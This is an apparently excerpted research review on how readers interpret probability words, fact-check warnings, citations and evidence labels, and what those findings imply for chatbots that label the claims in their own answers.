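The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, uses a well-studied set of standard labels for uncertainty, in which "very likely" means a probability above 90% and "unlikely" means one below 33%. *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014) tested these words in 24 countries and 17 languages. Participants read sentences from IPCC reports and estimated the probabilities that their authors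 had in mind.

*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016), which counts almost 11,000 responses, reports that people in every sample took the IPCC's probability terms to mean something closer to 50% than the panel intended. Fordham Now, the news site of Budescu's university, reports that the vast majority took "very likely" in a sentence about heat waves to mean around 70%. People also interpret the same term differently from one another. In an example from the review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, one reader takes "likely" to mean at least a 50% chance and another at least 75%, even though each may use the word consistently.

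*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) compares several language models and finds that they assign higher probabilities to probability words than people do. The models differed most on "possible", which people also have trouble agreeing on. So when a model writes "possible", readers may infer a lower chance than the model associates with the word.

People also infer more than a probability from these words. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, by Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, reports eight experiments with 4,150 people. In one, 481 UK residents put "unlikely" at 24% on average and "a small possibility" at 19%. But 48% thought that a scientist who called a temperature rise "unlikely" was disagreeing with other scientists, compared with 22% for "a small possibility". In another experiment, people thought an "unlikely" temperature forecast rested on weaker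 evidence than one described as "a small possibility". A similar difference for a rainfall forecast was too small to be reliable.

Readers therefore confuse likelihood, evidence and agreement, although evidence labels depend on the distinctions between them. Someone who takes "unlikely" as a sign of weak evidence may well also take "speculative" to mean "unlikely".

Saying that a claim is certain can make people trust it less. In *Do claims about certainty make estimates less certain?*, Teigen and Juanchich asked people to imagine two locals in a pub. One says that a town is 50 miles away, and the other says "I am certain" that another town is the same distance away. Most people (58%) thought the first speaker was more confident. Across nine studies with 2,784 people, participants often found claims marked "certain" less trustworthy than plain ones, and thought they were based more on judgement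 than on objective evidence. This is probably because people don't usually vouch for something obvious, so "certain" suggests that someone might disagree. A "high confidence" label on a routine fact might raise the same suspicion.

The word "confidence" confuses some experts too. In IPCC reports it describes the quality of the evidence and the agreement among scientists, while "likely" and similar words describe probability. A report can therefore call the collapse of an ocean current "very unlikely" with "high confidence". *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports* (Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier interviews in which some IPCC authors treated the two scales as interchangeable.

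Kause and colleagues also surveyed the reports' authors. Most knew the panel's guidance, but the probability ranges they gave for its terms only partly matched the official ones. When evidence was robust and agreement was high, 3% declined to assign any confidence level, but 14% declined when agreement was low. A claim that is both sourced and contested presents a similar difficulty, and ordinary readers have no guidance to consult.

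### The label word most open to misreading

None of these researchers tested the four label words, so any ranking of how easily they are misread has to be inferred from results on other wordings. "Inferred" is probably the most open to misreading. In everyday speech it can mean anything from a calculation to a hunch, and a labelling system would use it almost as broadly. The label would cover both the simple division behind Acme's 10% growth and the much less certain verdict that Acme is doing well. Some readers will probably dismiss the calculation as a guess, while others will trust the verdict as much as they would a calculation. "Possible" also covers a wide range of strengths, and people disagree widely about what it means.

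"Sourced" is easier to understand, but misreading it could do more harm. The interviewee who expected the AI to have "double-checked" might assume that someone had verified the source as well. Such a reader would accept Acme's $847.2 million without asking whether the company had counted its contracts properly.

The ordinary meaning of "speculative" is close to the intended one, but readers may take it to mean "probably false", which would be wrong for a forecast with good prospects but no proof. The experiments on "unlikely" make this confusion plausible, though they show the reverse, with readers taking a word about probability as a comment on the evidence.

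The plain meaning of "contested" is that sources disagree, and the experiment by Warren and colleagues came close to testing how readers take it. Some of its low-confidence wording described disagreement, such as "not all the sources I checked agree" under the labetalol answer. The gap in perceived accuracy between high and low confidence wasn't reliably larger or smaller with sentences like this than with simple marks such as "low confidence". Readers may treat disagreement as another sign that an answer is doubtful. The experiment can't confirm this, because participants rated how accurate the answer seemed and weren't asked what they thought the sources disagreed about.

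The physics version of the wording also shows that a label can mislead even a reader who understands it correctly. It suggested that there might be disagreement "in the math world" about how to calculate the block's acceleration, which is a routine use of Newton's second law.

### Whether a definition or a number helps

Explaining a word helps more when the explanation is right next to it. In a study by Budescu and colleagues, one group could consult the IPCC's table of definitions, while the other saw the numbers in each sentence, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, a news summary of the study, reports that the share of readings in line with the panel's definitions rose from 27% to 40% when people saw the numbers. *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, from the European Union's food safety agency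 (EFSA), cites evidence that making the table available reduced misreadings only slightly. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) also notes that people often ignore such guidelines. Explaining a chatbot's four labels on a help page would probably have a similarly small effect.

Definitions work better if they match how people already use the words. Budescu describes an analysis in which researchers asked people what the four probability words meant to them in daily life, then used the American answers to set new boundaries. About 40% of Australian and British readings of the IPCC's sentences fell within these boundaries, compared with 26% for the official ones. This gain came from changing the definitions, not from printing numbers beside the words. A company could do the same for evidence labels by asking users what "inferred" means to them before defining it, and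 choosing a different word if most say "guessed".

Most readings in the climate study missed the intended range even when the text included numbers. Numbers are also less useful for evidence labels than for phrases like "very likely", which stand for a range of probabilities and become more exact with a number. "Inferred" doesn't stand for a probability, so "inferred (85%)" would add a second message without explaining what "inferred" means. The interviews show that people could read that 85% in many ways. If a system is meant to show likelihood as well, it should spell it out, for instance as "85% chance that this figure is right".

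A short description of the claim's basis seems more promising. In the Acme answer, "sourced" could become "stated in Acme's report", and "inferred" could become "calculated from two reports". The forecast could be labeled "prediction, no source", and the accounting claim "auditor and analysts disagree". These phrases leave less room for interpretation than a single abstract word, and they help readers see where to start checking.

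Some indirect evidence supports this. Interviewees asked what confidence marks were based on, and participants in the experiment felt best equipped to judge an answer when it came with source icons and a sentence about confidence. They rated that information 3.50 out of 5 for sufficiency, compared with 3.34 for the confidence bubble. But people can feel informed without understanding what a label means. The descriptions should also be short, because longer explanations made participants in the study by Steyvers and colleagues more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A direct test would show people the 10% claim with either "inferred" or "calculated from two reports", then ask what the label guarantees and what they would check.

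## How a label changes belief in the claim it marks

A reader may know that "speculative" means there is no proof and still believe a forecast, or may see "sourced" and believe a figure more firmly than the source justifies. Researchers have measured these effects for years with fact-check labels on headlines, and more recently with citations and coloured highlights on AI answers. There are more headline experiments, but most of their labels came from outside fact-checkers and marked false stories, so the AI experiments are the better guide where the two kinds of evidence differ.

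### Warnings on false headlines

*Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers* (Martel and Rand, 2024) pooled 21 experiments with 14,133 people in the United States. Participants read 12 to 36 headlines, some true and some false. In 10 experiments they rated how accurate the headlines were, and in the other 11 they rated how likely they would be to share them. Randomly chosen participants saw fact-checkers' warnings on most of the false headlines, and the rest saw no warnings.

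The warnings reduced belief in the labelled headlines by 27.6% and willingness to share them by about 25%, relative to the group without warnings. If 30% of readers would otherwise have believed a false headline, a warning with that effect would lower the share to about 22%, so most of those readers would still believe it.

Martel and Rand mainly wanted to know whether labels work on people who distrust the labeller. They measured trust with eight questions, such as how often participants thought they could rely on fact-checkers to check the news fairly. MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Online Fact-Checker Labels Work* (2024), a summary of the research, reports that warning labels still cut belief by 12.9% and sharing by 16.7% among people with low trust in fact-checkers. The effect on belief was less than half the overall effect.

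People may respond to a labeller they distrust for several reasons. They may worry about their reputation if they share something with a warning on it, or their stated distrust may be partly a show of political loyalty. They may also respect fact-checkers' skill but object to their choice of stories. The most important explanation for AI answers is that a warning may prompt people to look harder at the headline itself. If so, a caution label could work even on users who don't trust the chatbot, but only where a closer look helps. Many invented headlines seem dubious on a second reading, but rereading usually won't reveal that a drug dose is wrong.

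Labels can also fail on claims that people care about deeply. *Trump, Twitter, and truth judgments* (2024) tested "disputed" tags on Donald Trump's false claims of fraud in the 2020 US election. According to PsyPost's *Disputed tags on election misinformation can backfire among Trump supporters*, the tags could backfire among his own voters. They made little difference to Joe Biden's voters, who already hardly believed the claims. Most questions to chatbots are less partisan, but a "contested" label on a political claim could meet the same resistance.

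### "Disputed" compared with "rated false"

In the research on headlines, the "disputed" tag is the closest equivalent to a "contested" label. Facebook used it for about a year from December 2016 on stories that fact-checkers had debunked. Clayton, Blair and colleagues (2021) compared it with a blunter "rated false" tag in *Real Solutions for Fake News?*. In May 2017 they showed 2,561 people nine political headlines, six false and three true. In the groups that saw tags, four of the six false headlines carried either "Disputed by Snopes.com and PolitiFact" or "Rated false by Snopes.com and PolitiFact".

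Without a tag, 29% of participants rated a false headline as somewhat or very accurate, compared with 19% when it was tagged "disputed" and 16% when it was tagged "rated false". The "rated false" tag reduced belief reliably more than "disputed" did, perhaps because "disputed" leaves it unclear how certain the verdict is.

For evidence labels, though, the similarity between the two results matters more. "Disputed" lowered belief by ten percentage points and "rated false" by 13, so readers seem to have treated a dispute as not much better than a refutation. That was the right response to these headlines, one of which claimed that Trump had plagiarised *Bee Movie* in his inaugural speech, but it would be wrong for the accounting claim in the Acme answer, where the auditor and the analysts both have a case. A reader who treats "contested" as nearly "false" there has sided with the analysts without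 hearing the argument.

The tag's wording may have encouraged this, because it mentioned only the fact-checkers who rejected the story. A label such as "auditor and analysts disagree" mentions both sides and might leave readers' belief nearer the middle. The experiment can't show whether it would, because competent people didn't disagree about any of the tagged headlines.

Clayton and colleagues found no consistent sign that people resisted tags on stories that suited their politics. They suggest that participants hadn't seen most of the headlines before and so had little attachment to them. People who consult a chatbot often know little about the subject, so labels on its answers may influence their beliefs at least as much as the tags influenced participants.

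### Labels that give no verdict

The labels "disputed" and "rated false" cast doubt on a story's truth, whereas an evidence label such as "inferred" only describes what a claim rests on. Experiments with notices about AI-made images suggest that readers would still count "inferred" against the claim.

*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 7,579 Americans in late 2023. Each participant saw one social media post with a misleading AI-generated image. Some posts had no label. In the first experiment, others were labeled "AI-generated", "artificial", "manipulated" or "false". After an unrelated task, participants rated how much they believed the post's claim.

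Every label lowered belief. "AI-generated" lowered it by 0.14 standard deviations, "false" by 0.23 and "manipulated" by 0.27. These effects are small, and some participants said they had overlooked the label at first. But "AI-generated" describes only how the image was made, and it still had more than half the effect of "false". Asked what the labels had conveyed, participants on average said that each label, including "AI-generated", had helped them at least somewhat to judge whether the content was true.

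The second experiment combined a notice about how the image was made with a warning that it "could mislead people". The combined labels had sizeable effects, but there was no evidence that either part strengthened the other. They reduced the image's credibility by less than the separate effects of the two parts added together. A claim labelled both speculative and contested would probably lose less credibility from the second label than from the first.

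All the images were misleading, so participants were right to believe them less. The experiments therefore can't show how the same labels would affect belief in accurate content. Wittenberg and colleagues cite earlier research in which an "AI-generated" label made both true and false headlines less believable, because readers assumed that AI had invented the whole story. An "inferred" label could likewise make readers doubt a true claim, even a calculation as simple as Acme's 10% growth.

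### What warnings do to true claims

General warnings also lower belief in true statements. Before showing any headlines, Clayton and colleagues gave some participants a Facebook-style message about misleading articles, with tips for spotting them. The message lowered the perceived accuracy of false headlines by 0.08 points on a four-point scale and that of true headlines by 0.12. Both effects are small, and the message didn't help people tell true headlines from false ones.

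Among people who also saw "rated false" tags on particular headlines, the general message did not have this drawback, and its estimated effect on belief in true headlines was close to zero. Perhaps the tags directed people's suspicion at specific headlines. This is a point in favour of labelling individual claims, since the standard notice that a chatbot can make mistakes is also a general warning.

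Other research has similar findings. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) reports three experiments with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. The experiments tested whether fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation also affected how people judged accurate information. People held fewer false beliefs but became more sceptical. PsyPost's *Study shows how efforts to combat misinformation might undermine trust* also describes research in which such efforts made accurate news less credible to people.

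Putting a warning directly on a true statement is a different error, and Wittenberg and colleagues cite evidence that it can damage trust in reliable content. Most headline experiments avoid this error because the researchers know which stories are false, but a checker labeling a chatbot's claims can mistake true ones for false. Suppose 21% of the chatbot's claims are wrong, the share that Niwa and colleagues found among checkable claims, and the checker puts a caution label on 80% of the wrong claims and 20% of the right ones. Out of 100 claims, it would label about 17 wrong ones and 16 right ones. Nearly half the caution labels would then reduce belief in a true claim, even though the checker handles four out of five claims correctly.

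A fact-checker who labels a true headline "false" has made a mistake, but a system that labels a forecast "speculative" has not, even if the forecast later comes true, because the evidence was missing when the reader saw it. A reader who becomes less sure of such a claim is responding sensibly. The label does harm when the evidence exists but the search missed it, or when the reader takes "speculative" to mean "false".

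### References and colours on AI answers

Li and Aral (2025) tested labels on AI answers in *Human Trust in AI Search*. In spring 2024 they recruited 4,927 US adults and gave them nine search queries with answers from Google's AI search. Five queries were about policy debates, such as whether gun control reduces crime. The other four were about inflation, jobs replaced by AI, vaccines for adults and the effects of climate change.

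Every group saw the same wording for each answer, and only the presentation differed. One group saw plain text, a second saw the text with clickable references, and a third saw it with coloured highlighting. A fourth group first read Google's explanation of how AI search works, and a fifth saw a line giving the percentage of users who had found such answers helpful. The last group saw the text laid out as an ordinary search result and read that AI had not written it.

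Participants rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy each answer was on seven-point scales. The trust score is the average of these ratings, with bias reversed. Participants also rated whether they would share the answer with an interested friend. The table shows how each group differed from the one that saw the plain AI answer.

| Presentation | Trust | Willingness to share | Time per answer | Clicks per answer |
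|---|---|---|---|---|
| References | +0.09 | +0.12 | +5.9 seconds | +0.33 |
| Coloured highlighting | −0.16 | −0.18 | −5.1 seconds | −0.41 |
| Explanation of AI search | −0.01 | +0.01 | −1.3 seconds | −0.44 |
| Other users' ratings | +0.02 | +0.02 | −1.7 seconds | −0.43 |
| Ordinary search result | +0.04 | +0.14 | −2.5 seconds | −0.57 |

References raised trust and highlighting lowered it, both by small but reliable amounts. The explanation had no reliable effect on trust or sharing. Ratings from other users also had no reliable effect on average, because high and low ratings had opposite effects. The researchers drew the percentages at random, so they carried no information about the answer, but people still trusted an answer 0.21 points less with a low percentage than with a high one. That difference was larger than the effect of adding references.

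#### Invalid references

Bad references raised trust about as much as good ones. For seven of the nine queries, Li and Aral made a second version of the answer, replacing one reference with a broken link (five answers) or a link to an irrelevant page (two answers). Each participant in the reference group saw a bad link in three of these seven answers. Trust was 0.02 points lower with a bad link, a difference that could easily be chance.

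The experiment left the answers' other references unchanged, so it shows that readers miss one bad link in an answer, not that they would trust an answer whose references were all invented. They missed a bad link even in the first answer they read, which they spent the most time on.

Google's answers to the two remaining queries needed no alteration because they already contained errors. Its answer about government policy to fight inflation included measures for fighting deflation, such as higher government spending and lower taxes, and cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". References reliably raised trust for only three of the nine queries. The inflation query was one of them, even though the title of the cited article was enough to reveal the error.

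References affected trust more among people without a college degree and people who had never worked in technology. Li and Aral didn't test whether these readers are also less able to judge the sources. If they are, unearned trust would be greatest among the people who would find it hardest to correct.

#### Green and orange highlighting

Li and Aral's highlighting, which they call a display of the AI's confidence, used the colours of Google's button for double-checking Gemini's answers. Participants read Google's explanation of the colours, in which orange means either conflicting search results or a lack of relevant ones. Li and Aral put green on statements with valid references and orange only on claims for which they had found conflicting evidence online, so orange is the nearest thing to a "contested" label in an experiment on AI answers.

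Each person in this group saw some answers with both colours and others with only orange. Li and Aral report that trust fell in both cases, and fell further with only orange. But their figures suggest that answers with both colours lost almost no trust. The average loss across the two versions was 0.157 points, and answers with only orange scored 0.338 points below those with both colours. If people saw the two versions about equally often, answers with only orange scored about 0.33 points below the plain ones, and answers with both colours scored within about 0.01 points of the plain ones.

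Li and Aral therefore go too far when they conclude that highlighting lowers trust whether the AI's confidence is high or low. No group saw only green highlighting, so its effect on its own is unknown. A safer reading is that caution marks lower trust in an answer when they are the only marks, and that marking the well-supported statements too restores most of the lost trust. If so, a system that displays only warnings would make its answers look worse than they are.

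Participants rated whole answers, not single statements. A reader who became warier of the orange statements and surer of the green ones might give the same overall rating as a reader who ignored the colours, so the ratings can't show whether readers used the labels as intended. The experiment also didn't compare right answers with wrong ones, so it measured how much readers trusted the answers but not whether they trusted right answers more than wrong ones.

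The effect also depended on the topic. Highlighting reliably lowered trust in the answers about inflation, taxes, healthcare, vaccines and climate change, but not in those about gun control, police oversight, immigration or AI and jobs. Participants trusted the gun control answers least and the climate answers most, so trust in the climate answers had further to fall. This pattern is worrying because conflicting material about climate change and vaccines is easy to find online even where experts agree. A checker that marks every such conflict would lower trust in some of the best-supported claims.

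People in the highlighting group also spent about five seconds less on each answer, roughly a tenth of their reading time, and even less when the only colour was orange. A caution label should have the opposite effect. They also clicked less, but so did every other group without references, so the drop in clicks is weak evidence about the effect of highlighting. The highlighted answers had no links, so participants couldn't investigate an orange statement from the page. Some may also have lost interest in an answer that seemed doubtful. A caution label with a link to the conflicting source might keep them reading.

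### Relevant links, random links and readers who check

For *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues had 303 participants each ask ten questions of their own on a website in March 2024. The website passed the questions to ChatGPT and showed at most three sentences of each reply. Depending on the group, replies came with zero, one or five citations. Some people got links relevant to the answer, and others got links left over from previous participants' questions. All participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

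People trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, but five citations raised trust no more than one did. Trust seems to depend much more on whether an answer has a citation than on how much evidence the citations represent. This matters for "sourced" labels, because a claim with one weak source would carry the same label as a claim with five good ones.

The website searched Google for ChatGPT's finished text and attached the top results, so even the relevant links were not the source of the answer. Nobody checked whether those pages supported the answer. Some probably did, but participants gave the answer credit for a connection that the system had invented afterwards. A "sourced" label would at least require the page to state the claim.

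Ding and colleagues conclude that citations raised trust even when they were random, but random links earned less trust than relevant ones. Li and Aral found almost no penalty for bad links, probably because the errors in their experiment were harder to see. They put a single wrong link in an otherwise normal set. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, every link a person saw in the random group came from someone else's question, so an answer about the distance to the Moon might cite a page on sales software. A reader who noticed one such mismatch could become suspicious of all the answers that followed. The references that chatbots invent are usually plausible, so they are closer to the hard-to-see errors in Li and Aral's experiment.

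Participants hovered over a citation to see its web address in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations, or about 10%. About 42% of the people shown citations did this at least once in ten answers, and those shown five citations were more likely to do it than those shown one. These figures may overstate how much checking went on, since hovering shows where a link goes but not whether the page supports the claim.

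People gave lower trust ratings to the answers whose sources they checked. Checking probably lowers trust, but doubt about an answer probably also prompts people to check its sources. Ding and colleagues also looked at answers with random links that people checked. These averaged 7.55 for trust, compared with 7.73 for answers with no citations, a difference small enough to be chance. Citations seem to have stopped raising trust once readers saw where the random links led, though the number of cases was small.

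### Unearned credit and undeserved doubt

A label's effect on belief thus depends much more on the label than on whether the claim deserves it. A citation can make readers trust a claim more than its source justifies, and a caution mark can make them doubt a sound claim. Readers rarely correct either error themselves. They left about nine in ten cited answers unchecked in one experiment and spent less time on highlighted answers in the other. The random confidence marks that Warren and colleagues tested also changed belief in right and wrong answers alike.

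A system that is unsure whether a page supports a claim should usually withhold the "sourced" label, because a false label is more dangerous than a missing one. But if the system withholds the label too readily, many sound claims will look weaker than they are.

Companies have a commercial reason to err toward too much trust. References make people trust an answer more, and caution labels on their own make them trust it less, so a company that picks its design by measuring users' trust will tend to add references and drop caution labels, even if it doesn't intend to mislead anyone. Li and Aral point out that only the search companies can run such experiments on their real products and are unlikely to publish the results. Outsiders may never learn whether a company removed a caution label because it confused people or because it made the product look bad.

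### What changes when an assistant labels its own claims

Readers who distrust a website can still believe the fact-checkers who label its headlines. When a chatbot labels its own answer, the claim and the label come from the same source, or at least the same company. Users' distrust or excessive trust of the chatbot would then affect how much they believe both. The 27.6% reduction in belief that Martel and Rand found therefore can't be carried over to chatbots that label their own answers.

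A chatbot's own labels could affect belief more or less than labels from someone else. *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (2024) describes the evidence on who issues a warning as mixed, though it cites an experiment in which fact-checkers' labels generally discouraged sharing more than other warnings did. That would suggest that a chatbot's own labels have a weaker effect. However, people may find a warning more convincing when it goes against the interests of whoever gives it. A chatbot gains nothing obvious by marking its own forecast "speculative", but it is vouching for itself when it marks its own figure "sourced". On that reasoning, readers should discount "sourced" more than "speculative", yet the experiments on citations give little sign that they discount it enough.

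Readers should also respond differently to fact-check labels and evidence labels. A reader who sees "rated false" should stop believing the headline, so a larger drop in belief is always better. A "contested" label should move belief only as far as uncertainty, and an "inferred" label may not need to change it at all if the premises are sound. A caution label that lowered belief as much as a fact-check label does would often do harm by making readers too doubtful.

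Sharing, which Martel and Rand measured in about half their experiments, is also less important for chatbots. The main risk with a false headline is that it spreads, whereas with a false claim in an AI answer it is that the person who asked will act on it, for example by taking the wrong dose. Neither accuracy ratings nor willingness to share can measure how often that happens.

The orange highlighting is the closest test so far of a system that labels its own work, because participants believed that Google's search had checked an answer from Google's AI. They still trusted answers with only orange marks about a third of a point less. A company's warning about its own product can therefore change what people believe, even without an outside fact-checker. But participants already knew Google Search, which is a separate tool from the model that wrote the answer. Readers may respond differently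 if a chatbot marks its own sentence as "contested".

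## What readers conclude about claims left without a label

A label also affects the claims around it. If a chatbot marks one sentence "speculative" and leaves the next one unlabeled, readers may assume that the unlabeled sentence has passed a check. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) found that warnings on some false news headlines made people believe the unlabeled headlines more, whether those were true or false.

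How often readers can misread unlabeled claims depends on coverage, the share of an answer's claims that carry any label. Full coverage would prevent the problem, but most systems will probably leave some claims unlabeled, either because checking every claim takes too many resources or because the designers want to keep the answer readable.

### Why a missing warning counts as evidence

Readers can reasonably believe a claim more when it has no warning. Pennycook and colleagues model a reader who starts with some belief that a headline is true, and who estimates how likely fact-checkers are to have checked it and how often they make mistakes. The reader updates by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. A warning lowers the reader's belief in the headline, while the lack of one raises it because the warnings have taken some of the false headlines out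 of the group without warnings.

In a simple version of the model, let *p* be the reader's initial belief, *c* the chance that fact-checkers examined the headline, and *e* the chance that they got it wrong if they did. A true headline stays unmarked with probability 1 − *ce*, and a false one with probability 1 − *c*(1 − *e*). The reader's belief in an unmarked headline is then

*p*(1 − *ce*) / [*p*(1 − *ce*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*(1 − *e*))].

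This is higher than *p* as long as *e* is below one half, meaning that the checkers are right more often than wrong.

Suppose that 70 of every 100 claims in AI answers are true, and that a checker flags half of the false claims and none of the true ones. It flags 15 claims and leaves 85 unmarked, 70 of which are true, so an unmarked claim has about an 82% chance of being true. A reader who raises their confidence in unmarked claims from 70% to 82% is right on average, but also becomes more confident in the 15 false claims that the checker missed.

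A reader who overrates the checker will trust unmarked claims too much. Someone who thinks it catches 90% of false claims will give unmarked ones a 96% chance of being true (0.70/0.73), although only 82% are true. The table shows the effect for different checkers, assuming that readers completely reject any flagged claim. Without flags, readers would give every claim, true or false, a 70% chance of being true.

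| False claims the checker catches | Unmarked claims that are true | Average belief in false claims if the reader knows the catch rate | Average belief in false claims if the reader assumes 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 72% | 65% | 86% |
| 25% | 76% | 57% | 72% |
| 50% | 82% | 41% | 48% |
| 90% | 96% | 10% | 10% |

A reader who knows what share of false claims the checker flags always believes false claims less, on average, than they would without flags. A reader who assumes the checker flags 90% of them believes false claims more, on average, if it actually flags fewer than about 27%. Flags therefore raise average belief in false claims only if readers overestimate the checker. Even readers who don't overestimate it, though, believe each false claim it misses somewhat more than they would without flags.

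Real checkers also flag some true claims. The checker in the earlier example flags 80% of wrong claims and 20% of right ones, in answers where 21% of claims are wrong. It leaves about 67 of every 100 claims unmarked, and about 63 of those are right. So 94% of unmarked claims are right, compared with 79% of all claims. Readers therefore have good reason to trust unmarked claims more, but they will also put more trust in the roughly four that are wrong.

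### Two experiments with headlines

In the summer of 2017, Pennycook and colleagues showed 5,271 Americans 24 political headlines, 12 of them false. One group saw no warnings, while the other saw "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" on six of the false headlines. Participants rated the accuracy of each headline, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

False headlines averaged 0.220 in the group without warnings. In the group with warnings, false headlines averaged 0.187 if they had a warning and 0.229 if they didn't. True headlines, which never had a warning, averaged 0.530 in the first group and 0.542 in the second. Overall, unmarked headlines averaged about 0.011 higher in the second group, roughly a third of the 0.032 decrease for headlines with a warning. Both effects are very small, perhaps because many people overlooked the warnings.

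The researchers also asked some participants what a missing warning meant. About 22% thought fact-checkers had verified the unmarked headlines, and another 28% gave an answer other than "not yet checked". This supports the model's explanation, but the model doesn't predict the size of the effect well. When some headlines carried warnings, 12 of the 18 unmarked ones were true, so a reader who knew the proportions would have raised their estimate of the chance that an unmarked headline was true from 50% to 67%. Participants didn't know the proportions, and their ratings barely changed.

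In February 2019, a second experiment asked 1,568 people whether they would consider sharing headlines on social media. Each saw 16 true headlines and 16 false ones. The warning was now the word "FALSE" stamped in red across the picture, and the instructions said that Snopes, a fact-checking website, had checked 75% of the headlines. One group saw no stamps, and another saw "FALSE" on 12 of the false headlines. A third group saw those stamps and also "TRUE" on 12 of the true headlines. The table shows how often people would consider sharing each kind of headline.

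| Headline | No stamps | "FALSE" stamps only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" stamps |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, stamped | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False, unstamped | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True, stamped | – | – | 46.0% |
| True, unstamped | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |

When only false headlines had stamps, people became more willing to share headlines without them. Pennycook and colleagues again put this effect at about a third of the warning's effect, although judging by the percentages, it appears to be nearly half for false headlines alone. Having no stamp therefore increased people's willingness to share a false headline that fact-checkers had missed by roughly as much as a "TRUE" stamp did for a true headline.

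Adding "TRUE" stamps removed the effect, as the model predicts. If fact-checkers stamp every headline they check, a missing stamp means only that a headline hasn't been checked, not that it is true or false. The share of participants who thought unstamped headlines had been verified fell from 38% to 16%. In MIT News' *The catch to putting warning labels on fake news*, David Rand, one of the researchers, calls the original inference "perfectly rational" and recommends verification labels because they remove the ambiguity.

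But people were less willing to share unstamped headlines when other headlines had stamps than when none did. Sharing of unstamped true headlines fell from 40.9% to 35.2%. The model predicts no change. Pennycook and colleagues take the drop as a sign that sharing depends on more than perceived accuracy. For example, people may prefer to share something with a visible endorsement when they have the choice.

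Both sets of stamps still did more good than harm. On average across stamped and unstamped headlines, "FALSE" stamps alone cut the sharing of false headlines from about 30% to 21% and raised the sharing of true ones from 41% to 44.5%. With both stamps, people shared 17% of false headlines and 43% of true ones. The gap in sharing between true and false headlines grew from 11 points to 23 with "FALSE" stamps alone, and to 26 with both.

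The overall effect of warnings could be different where fact-checkers catch fewer errors. Pennycook and colleagues estimate that if fewer than a third of false headlines carried warnings, the warnings would increase overall belief in false headlines and sharing of them. Their sharing data fit that figure, but the accuracy ratings in their first experiment suggest a threshold closer to a quarter. Both estimates assume that the implied truth effect is equally strong whatever share of false headlines carries a warning. They note that the effect may be weaker if people believe that most headlines go unchecked.

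### A test that found no effect, and some related findings

Clayton and colleagues also tested whether "disputed" and "rated false" tags on some headlines changed belief in the unmarked ones. They found no effect, whether the unmarked headlines were true or false.

This conflicts less with the findings of Pennycook and colleagues than it seems. A rise of 0.011 on a scale from 0 to 1 is only about 0.03 points on the four-point scale that Clayton and colleagues used. Their experiment yielded about 23,000 ratings, compared with 126,000 in the first experiment by Pennycook and colleagues, so it could easily have missed an effect that small. Clayton and colleagues report only that they found no evidence of "large spillover effects". Their participants also saw only nine headlines, so they had less chance to notice a pattern. However, two-thirds of the false headlines had tags, compared with half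 in the larger experiment, which should have made a missing tag more informative.

The second experiment by Pennycook and colleagues favoured a bigger effect because the stamps were hard to miss and participants knew that most headlines had been checked. The best reading of all three experiments is that the effect is real but small when warnings are subtle, and larger when they are prominent and readers think the checking is thorough.

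Explaining the labels doesn't prevent the implied truth effect. Participants who saw only "FALSE" stamps had read that an unstamped headline was either unchecked or found to be true, yet 38% concluded that the unstamped headlines had been verified. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) likewise describes the effect as persisting after such an explanation. A note at the bottom of an AI answer saying that unlabeled claims may be unchecked would probably not be enough.

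Labels that don't indicate whether a claim is true can have a similar effect. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes an experiment in which labels on AI-generated images made people more receptive to false claims that came with human-made images. An "inferred" label might likewise make readers more receptive to the unlabeled claims next to it.

A label's effect also seems to depend on contrast with other items. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* cites an experiment with Airbnb profiles, all written by people, in which calling a profile AI-written lowered trust only if participants believed the set mixed AI-written and human-written profiles. An AI answer with labels on only some of its claims always presents a similar mixture, of labeled and unlabeled claims.

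### Three ways to label an AI answer

If the system put warning labels only on doubtful claims, the Acme answer would have labels on the forecast and the accounting claim but not on the $847.2 million or the 10% growth. Readers could not tell that one unlabeled figure is a quotation and the other a calculation, or whether the system had checked either.

The implied truth effect could be stronger in AI answers than on social media. People know that nobody can check every post, but they may well expect a chatbot that labels one sentence to have examined the whole answer. Participants in the second headline experiment were in a similar position, because they knew that most headlines had been checked.

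Flags on some claims in an AI answer may instead lower trust in the unmarked ones. Headlines come from many publishers, so a warning on one is little evidence about the reliability of the others. The claims in an AI answer all come from the same model, so a flagged error is evidence that the model may have made others. Suppose a reader starts out thinking that 90% of a chatbot's claims are true, then lowers this estimate to 70% after seeing several flags. If the reader thinks the checker catches half of the false claims, their confidence in an unmarked claim falls from 90% to 82%. Li and Aral found that answers with only orange marks lost trust, while answers with both colours lost almost none, which suggests that readers do extend their doubt to unmarked claims.

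Claims also go without a label while they are still being checked. Pennycook and colleagues cite a leaked email according to which Facebook took more than three days to tag a story after fact-checkers had disputed it, and the story circulated without a warning during that time. A chatbot that displays its answer before its checker has finished would have the same problem for a few seconds or minutes. A "still checking" mark would be a simple remedy.

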